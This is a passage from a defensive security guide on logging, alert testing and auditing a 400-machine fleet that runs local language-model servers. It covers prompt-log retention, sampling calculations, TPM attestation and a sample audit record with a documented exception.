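Oesch and colleagues recommend logging prompts and responses along with user IDs, times and session data. They also recommend alerts for unusual numbers of code requests and for questions about the system. Logging full prompts is reasonable on a server that strangers might reach, because the logs can show what an intruder asked for and which confidential documents were sent to the model through a stolen account. Sysdig could describe the attack tool that used an open Ollama server only because it had the tool's full instructions.

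A log of every prompt is a valuable target for attackers. Developers paste in source code that contains keys, managers paste in personnel files, and some employees ask about their health. A central log collects these prompts from many laptops in one place, where one stolen administrator account could expose them all. Staff who know that their employer reads every prompt may also switch to a personal account with a cloud provider, which defeats the purpose of running models locally.

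Automatic filters can recognize keys that follow a known pattern, but not a password in the middle of a sentence, so it is safer to leave out the text altogether. An example in GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* keeps the structure of a request for code suggestions, including the file name and programming language, but replaces the code before and after the cursor with "[FILTERED]". File names can also be sensitive, so the organization should check them before copying this approach.

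For the 400 machines, the best default is to record the fields in the table above and no prompt text. The following retention periods are a proposal, and the organization should have its data protection officer review them:

| Record | Retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, without text | 90 days | Enough to trace most misuse of an account |
| Model changes and administrator logins | 1 year | In Rapid7's scan, some intruders' markers had gone unnoticed for five months |
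| Full prompts | Off; for a named investigation, 14 days | The text may contain secrets and personal data |

An investigation that needs full prompts should cover only one server or one account. Two people should have to approve it, and the log should be encrypted with a key that ordinary server administrators don't have. In Europe, data protection law requires employers to have a specific purpose for collecting such data and to limit how long they keep it. Some countries also require them to consult staff representatives first.

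With this default, investigators can't recover text from before an investigation began. If an account leaks documents in March and nobody notices until April, the records will show when the account sent unusually large requests, but not which documents they contained. A team that handles especially sensitive files may reasonably decide to keep full prompts for a few days, and it should tell its members if it does.

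### How much space the logs need

If the organization collected a record of every request from all 400 machines, each averaging 200 requests a day, it would collect 80,000 records a day. The table uses decimal units, in which a megabyte is 1,000 kilobytes.

| Contents of each record | Size | Per day | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's fields only | 1 KB | 80 MB | 7.2 GB |
| The same, with a short prompt and answer | 8 KB | 640 MB | 57.6 GB |
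| The same, with a coding tool's full request | 100 KB | 8 GB | 720 GB |

The logs in the first two rows would fit on an ordinary laptop, so storage isn't a good reason to skip logging or to delete records after a week. The third row is more realistic for developers, because a coding tool may resend the conversation and several source files with every request. Log services often charge by volume, so logging full prompts at that size is expensive as well as risky.

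The average rate is low, about one record per second, or three per second if all the requests fall within an eight-hour day. But an automated job can send thousands of requests in a few minutes, so the collector needs spare capacity for bursts. EDR events are additional and usually take up far more space than the request records.

### Timing an alert from start to finish

A rule can be correct and still fail because a log never arrives or the message goes to someone who has left. The administrator therefore needs to test the whole path with a harmless event. A good choice is a create request from an ordinary test account, which the proxy should refuse:

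`date -u; curl -i -H "Authorization: Bearer $USER_TOKEN" -d '{"model":"alert-test-01","from":"APPROVED_MODEL"}' https://SERVER/api/create`

The name `alert-test-01` makes the request easy to find in every log. Only the test's organizer should know the exact time, so that the person on call responds as usual. A successful run might look like this:

| Event | Time | Since the request |
|---|---|---|
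| The test account sends the request, and the proxy refuses and records it | 10:01:00 | 0 seconds |
| The collector receives the record | 10:01:20 | 20 seconds |
| The rule runs and raises an alert | 10:05:00 | 4 minutes |
| The person on call opens the alert | 10:13:00 | 12 minutes |

This rule runs every five minutes, like Elastic's rule for Ollama, so most of the first four minutes is spent waiting for the next run. Running it every minute would shorten the wait but put more load on the log system. A reasonable target is an alert within 10 minutes and a response within 30 minutes during working hours.

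The administrator should repeat the request at several points in the five-minute cycle, including 10 seconds before the rule runs. Suppose a request at 10:04:50 reaches the collector at 10:05:10. The search at 10:05 misses it because it hasn't arrived. If the search at 10:10 covers only events that happened after 10:05, it misses the request too, and no alert appears. The administrator can prevent this by having each search cover more than the last five minutes, for example 10 minutes, and removing duplicate alerts.

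EDR needs its own test, on an isolated Linux machine. The administrator makes a copy of the shell under the name of the runtime and has it start a second shell, which prints the current account:

`cp /bin/bash /tmp/ollama; date -u; /tmp/ollama -c 'sh -c id; true'`

The EDR should raise the alert for a shell that Ollama started. If the rule identifies Ollama by its full path, the copy must be at that path on the test machine. If an allow-list blocks the copy, the administrator puts the list in audit mode on that machine for the test. Afterward, the administrator deletes the copy and turns enforcement back on.

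Two more checks test for false alarms and missing logs. An ordinary chat request from the test account should raise no alert. Then the administrator stops the program that forwards logs from one server. Within 15 minutes, the collector should raise an alert that the server has stopped sending logs, because an intruder may stop them before doing anything else. An idle server can look the same as a broken one, so each server should send a short test record every five minutes.

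## Auditing a fleet against the baseline

Each control in the baseline now has its own test, from the connection attempt on port 11434 to the timed alert. The auditor combines the results to decide whether the 400 machines meet the baseline. Someone other than a control's owner should do the testing, because owners tend to repeat the checks that worked when they set the control up.

### Four grades of evidence

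The US government's main guide to testing security controls is NIST SP 800-53A, the companion to the SP 800-53 catalog, which NIST (2025) last updated in August 2025. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the guide's procedures for organizations outside the government and describes three assessment methods. An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview the people responsible, or test a mechanism by using it and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

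These methods produce evidence of varying quality. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) defines four grades of evidence, illustrated here with a model server's port.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | A written policy or a statement in an interview | The baseline closes port 11434 to other machines | Nobody applied the policy |
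| Fair | A copy of the settings, such as a report from management software | The report lists the firewall as on | The report is old or incomplete |
| Good | The setting, read on the machine itself | `ufw status verbose` shows that the firewall blocks incoming connections | Something else overrides the setting |
| Excellent | An attempted action that the control blocks or detects | Another machine tries to connect and fails | Other routes, and later changes |

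The policy, the management report and the firewall's status page can all be accurate while the port is open. Suppose a developer runs Ollama in a container on an Ubuntu workstation and starts it with `-p 11434:11434`. The policy forbids outside connections, the management report lists the firewall as on, and the firewall's status page shows the same. But a colleague can still fetch the model list from another laptop.

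Traffic to a published container port bypasses ufw, as Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* confirms. The auditor read the ufw setting correctly, but it doesn't apply to this traffic.

Attempting an action has limits too. The same workstation would have passed if it had been asleep, so the auditor also needs to try a connection that should succeed. Some requirements can't be tested this way. For example, the auditor has to read the approvals to find out whether two people approved an investigation that recorded full prompts. The auditor should use the best practical grade for each control and record which one.

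NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition but still usable as a model, advises starting with any control that later assessments depend on, which here is the inventory. NIST also suggests combining tests that examine the same object, so an auditor who has logged in to a workstation can check its runtime versions, listening ports and model hashes in the same session.

### How many machines to test

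A script can read the runtime's version on all 400 machines, so the auditor doesn't need to sample for that check. Hands-on tests, such as trying to start an unapproved program, take longer, so the auditor can run them on a random sample of machines.

Suppose 20 of the 400 machines (5%) fail a control, and the auditor picks 55 without picking any machine twice. The chance that the first one passes is 380/400. If it does, 379 of the remaining 399 machines pass, so the chance for the second is 379/399. This continues to 326/346 for the 55th. The chance that all 55 pass, and the sample misses the problem, is the product:

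380/400 × 379/399 × … × 326/346 ≈ 0.048

The chance of including at least one failing machine is therefore 1 − 0.048, or about 95%. With a sample of 54, it is just under 95%, at 94.9%. A quick estimate, 1 − 0.95⁵⁵, gives 94%, which is slightly too low because it ignores how each pick changes the mix of remaining machines.

| Machines that fail, out of 400 | Chance that a sample of 55 includes at least one |
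|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 40 | 99.8% |

If all 55 sampled machines pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 in the whole fleet would fail. That is acceptable for a missing log setting on a laptop, but not for a flaw that lets an intruder in through a single machine.

Official samples can be much smaller, as in Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certification that includes hands-on tests. *Cyber Essentials Plus Sample-Size Rules, Explained from the Assessor's Side*, by the certification body Net Sec Group, gives a sample of five for 61 or more devices with the same version and edition of an operating system. If all 400 machines were in one such group and 20 failed, a sample of five would have only a 23% chance of including a failed machine. A sample that small can show whether the standard setup is right, since an error in it would appear on nearly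 every device, but it will usually miss the few machines that someone has changed. *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ties the number of devices to how much an organization's setups vary.

The 400 machines vary considerably, especially the workstations. A random sample of 55 would include about 11 of the 80 workstations. If 4 of the 80 failed a control, a sample of 11 would have only a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would need to sample 42 workstations to raise that chance to 95%. An organization that worries most about its developers' workstations should sample them separately, even though this means checking more machines.

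The auditor should test all 10 shared servers. A random sample of 55 machines from the whole fleet has a 22% chance of including no servers, and one badly configured server can expose the conversations of everyone who uses it. Net Sec Group also tests every server. The auditor then samples 55 of the other 390 machines, for a total of 65. On Linux, `shuf -n 55 machines.txt` picks the 55 at random from a file that lists those 390 machines, one per line.

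Only the auditors should know which machines they will test. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) reports that a few organizations had failed the patching test and then updated only the sampled devices. IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials, now has assessors add a new random sample to the retest. According to Jisc's *Cyber Essentials Plus* (2026), an organization that shows the same flaws in the second sample fails the Plus assessment and loses its basic certificate. One that refuses to provide the devices also fails but keeps the basic certificate, so an organization that knows its other machines are unpatched does better by refusing.

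The organization in the example can avoid both problems by running its own audit. After a failure, the owner fixes the whole class. The auditor then draws a second sample from machines that were not in the first, without giving the 72 hours' notice that Jisc describes.

### Machines missing from the list

The calculation assumes that every machine had the same chance of selection. If the auditor draws the sample from the management system, a contractor's laptop that was never enrolled cannot be selected, and even testing all 400 machines on the list would miss it. Unenrolled machines are also more likely to fail the baseline, since nobody pushes settings or updates to them.

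An auditor needs device lists from sources other than the management system, such as Wi-Fi and VPN logins, the addresses the network has handed out, and purchase records. Any device that appears in one of these but not in the management system needs an explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate expects organizations to run automated device discovery at least every two weeks and to treat unknown devices as suspicious until someone has identified them. Net Sec Group often runs a discovery scan before it calculates the sample. Jisc says that success in certifying a whole organization depends on the quality of its asset management.

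The auditor can also check for devices missing from the inventory by picking 20 employees at random, asking to see every computer they use for work, and looking each one up. This can find a personal laptop that never joins the office network.

Some machines on the list will be unreachable during the audit. Replacing them with machines that are online would bias the sample, because a laptop that rarely connects also misses updates. The Australian guide records such cases separately as "no visibility", and Ross and Pillitteri include missing information under "other than satisfied", neither of which counts as a pass.

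### What device health attestation shows

Malware that controls the operating system can send false settings to the management software. Device health attestation makes this harder by using a security chip. Most recent PCs and many servers have one called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), sometimes built into the processor. Macs have no TPM, and Apple offers its own form of attestation. With a TPM, it works as follows:

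1. At startup, the firmware hashes the next program in the chain, the boot loader, and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel.
2. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers: new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new hash). Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and it resets only when the machine restarts. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual hashes.
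3. A server sends the machine a random number. The TPM signs this number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, and looks for its random number, which proves that the answer is new.
5. The server repeats the calculation with the hashes in the log. If it gets the signed value, the log is complete and nobody has altered it. The server then compares the entries with its policy, for example to see whether the machine loaded an approved boot loader.

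Malware that replaced the boot loader could edit the log, but the edited log would no longer produce the signed value. Attestation is therefore better evidence of how a device started than a management report.

A boot record provides almost no evidence about the runtime. Ollama usually starts after the boot measurements have ended, so two laptops can have the same valid record while one runs version 0.40.17 and the other runs 0.17.0, which has a memory leak. A genuine driver with a known flaw also produces a normal record, as does a machine that an intruder broke into an hour after startup. A laptop that sleeps every night may go weeks without a new record.

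On Linux, IMA can continue the measurements after startup by adding the hash of each program as it loads. A server could then detect a counterfeit copy of Ollama if it had an up-to-date list of acceptable hashes, but the hashes would not show what the program did after loading. The audit should use attestation for the startup chain and test the runtime separately.

### A one-page audit record

The record begins with the scope, the sample and anything the auditor could not test. The example below shows how it might continue for an audit of the 400 machines from November 30 to December 4, 2026, in which the auditor tested all 10 servers and 55 other machines by hand. A real record would also name the owners.

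| Control | Test | Result | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compare Wi-Fi and VPN logins with the device list | Pass: every device identified | Device manager | Repeat by December 18 |
| Network | Connect to the runtime's port on 65 machines from another machine | Pass: no connection | Network administrator | Repeat by March 5 |
| Authentication | Try a password without a second factor, then a revoked token, on 10 servers | Pass: all refused | Identity administrator | Repeat by January 4 |
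| Patching | Read the version in use on 400 machines | **Fail:** server 9 runs vLLM 0.24.0 | Server administrator | Exception ends January 29 |
| Program signatures | Offer an altered installer to a test machine | Pass: refused | Device manager | Repeat by March 5 |
| Model files | Offer four altered model folders to the check before loading | Pass: all refused | Model administrator | Repeat by March 5 |
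| Allow-list | Start a harmless unapproved program on 65 machines | Pass: all blocked | Device manager | Repeat by March 5 |
| EDR and logs | Send a forbidden create request and time the alert | Pass: 4 minutes | Security lead | Repeat by January 4 |

Server 9 is one of the two shared servers without Ollama. Its version of vLLM still has the Nemotron-VL memory flaw, CVE-2026-116177, because a research group's add-on does not work with the fixed version yet. The exception goes below the table:

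| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and reason | Server 9 only; the group needs eight weeks to rewrite its add-on |
| Compensating measure | The server loads no Nemotron-VL model, and the proxy admits only the group's six members |
| Test of the measure | On December 4, a request for a Nemotron-VL model failed, and the proxy refused a user from outside the group |
| Risk | High before the measure, low after it |
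| Approved by | Head of IT |
| Review | January 4 |
| End | January 29, or sooner if someone publishes another flaw in version 0.24.0 |

The last condition is there because the measure addresses only one flaw. The fields follow the Australian guide, which limits any exception to one year. The guide also requires compensating measures to give protection equivalent to that of the original control, so the auditor has to test them just as thoroughly.

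Under the British specification, one failed test fails the whole assessment, even if every other test passes, unless the specification itself makes an exception. The Australian Signals Directorate lets an organization meet its target despite a gap if a formal exception and strong compensating measures cover it, but not if the organization simply accepts the risk. In one of its examples, an organization left multi-factor authentication off a cloud service to save effort and avoid complaints from users, and the assessor ruled that it had missed its target.

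Under the Australian rule, the 400 machines meet the baseline with one exception. That exception must not renew automatically, so if the add-on isn't ready on January 29, the server administrator has to update vLLM anyway, take the server out of use or ask the head of IT for a new decision.

### When to repeat the tests

IASME defines a Cyber Essentials certificate as an assessment as of the day it was issued. An internal audit also shows only the fleet's state when it was tested. If a control can fail at any time and the organization tests it every 90 days, a failure goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Daily testing reduces the average to half a day, so the organization should automate the tests of whatever changes most often.

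The intervals below are a proposal. The ones for discovery and version checks are based on the Australian guide, which calls for daily vulnerability scans of online services and weekly scans of common applications such as browsers.

| Test | Servers | Laptops and workstations | Repeat early after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unknown devices | Every 2 weeks | Every 2 weeks | A new office or a new device class |
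| Version in use | Daily | Weekly | A published flaw |
| Port and login tests | Monthly | Every 3 months, on a sample | A new runtime version, or a change to Docker, the firewall or the proxy |
| Altered installer and model folders | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | A new version of the tool that checks them |
| Allow-list | Every 3 months | Every 3 months, on a sample | A new runtime version or a changed rule |
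| Alert test | Monthly | Every 3 months, on a sample | A change to the EDR or the log collector |

A new runtime version can change a default address, add a path to the interface or load a new unsigned library. Before the rollout, the administrator should run the port, login and allow-list tests on one machine of each class. Afterward, the administrator should repeat the port test on a few machines, because the test machines may not reflect every setting that users have changed.

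A new device class needs a full set of tests. If Windows laptops pass, for example, that is no evidence that the small Linux machines a team buys to run models on its desks will pass too. The auditor should test each of the first 10 devices in the new class, while a setup mistake is still easy to correct.

When a flaw is published, the auditor should check the version on every machine the same day, including machines that passed the day before. If the organization relies on temporary protection until a patch arrives, the auditor should test that too. For a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, for example, the auditor would try to connect to port 50052 from the staff network. The auditor should also reread the open exceptions, because the new flaw may affect a machine that someone has allowed to stay on an old version.
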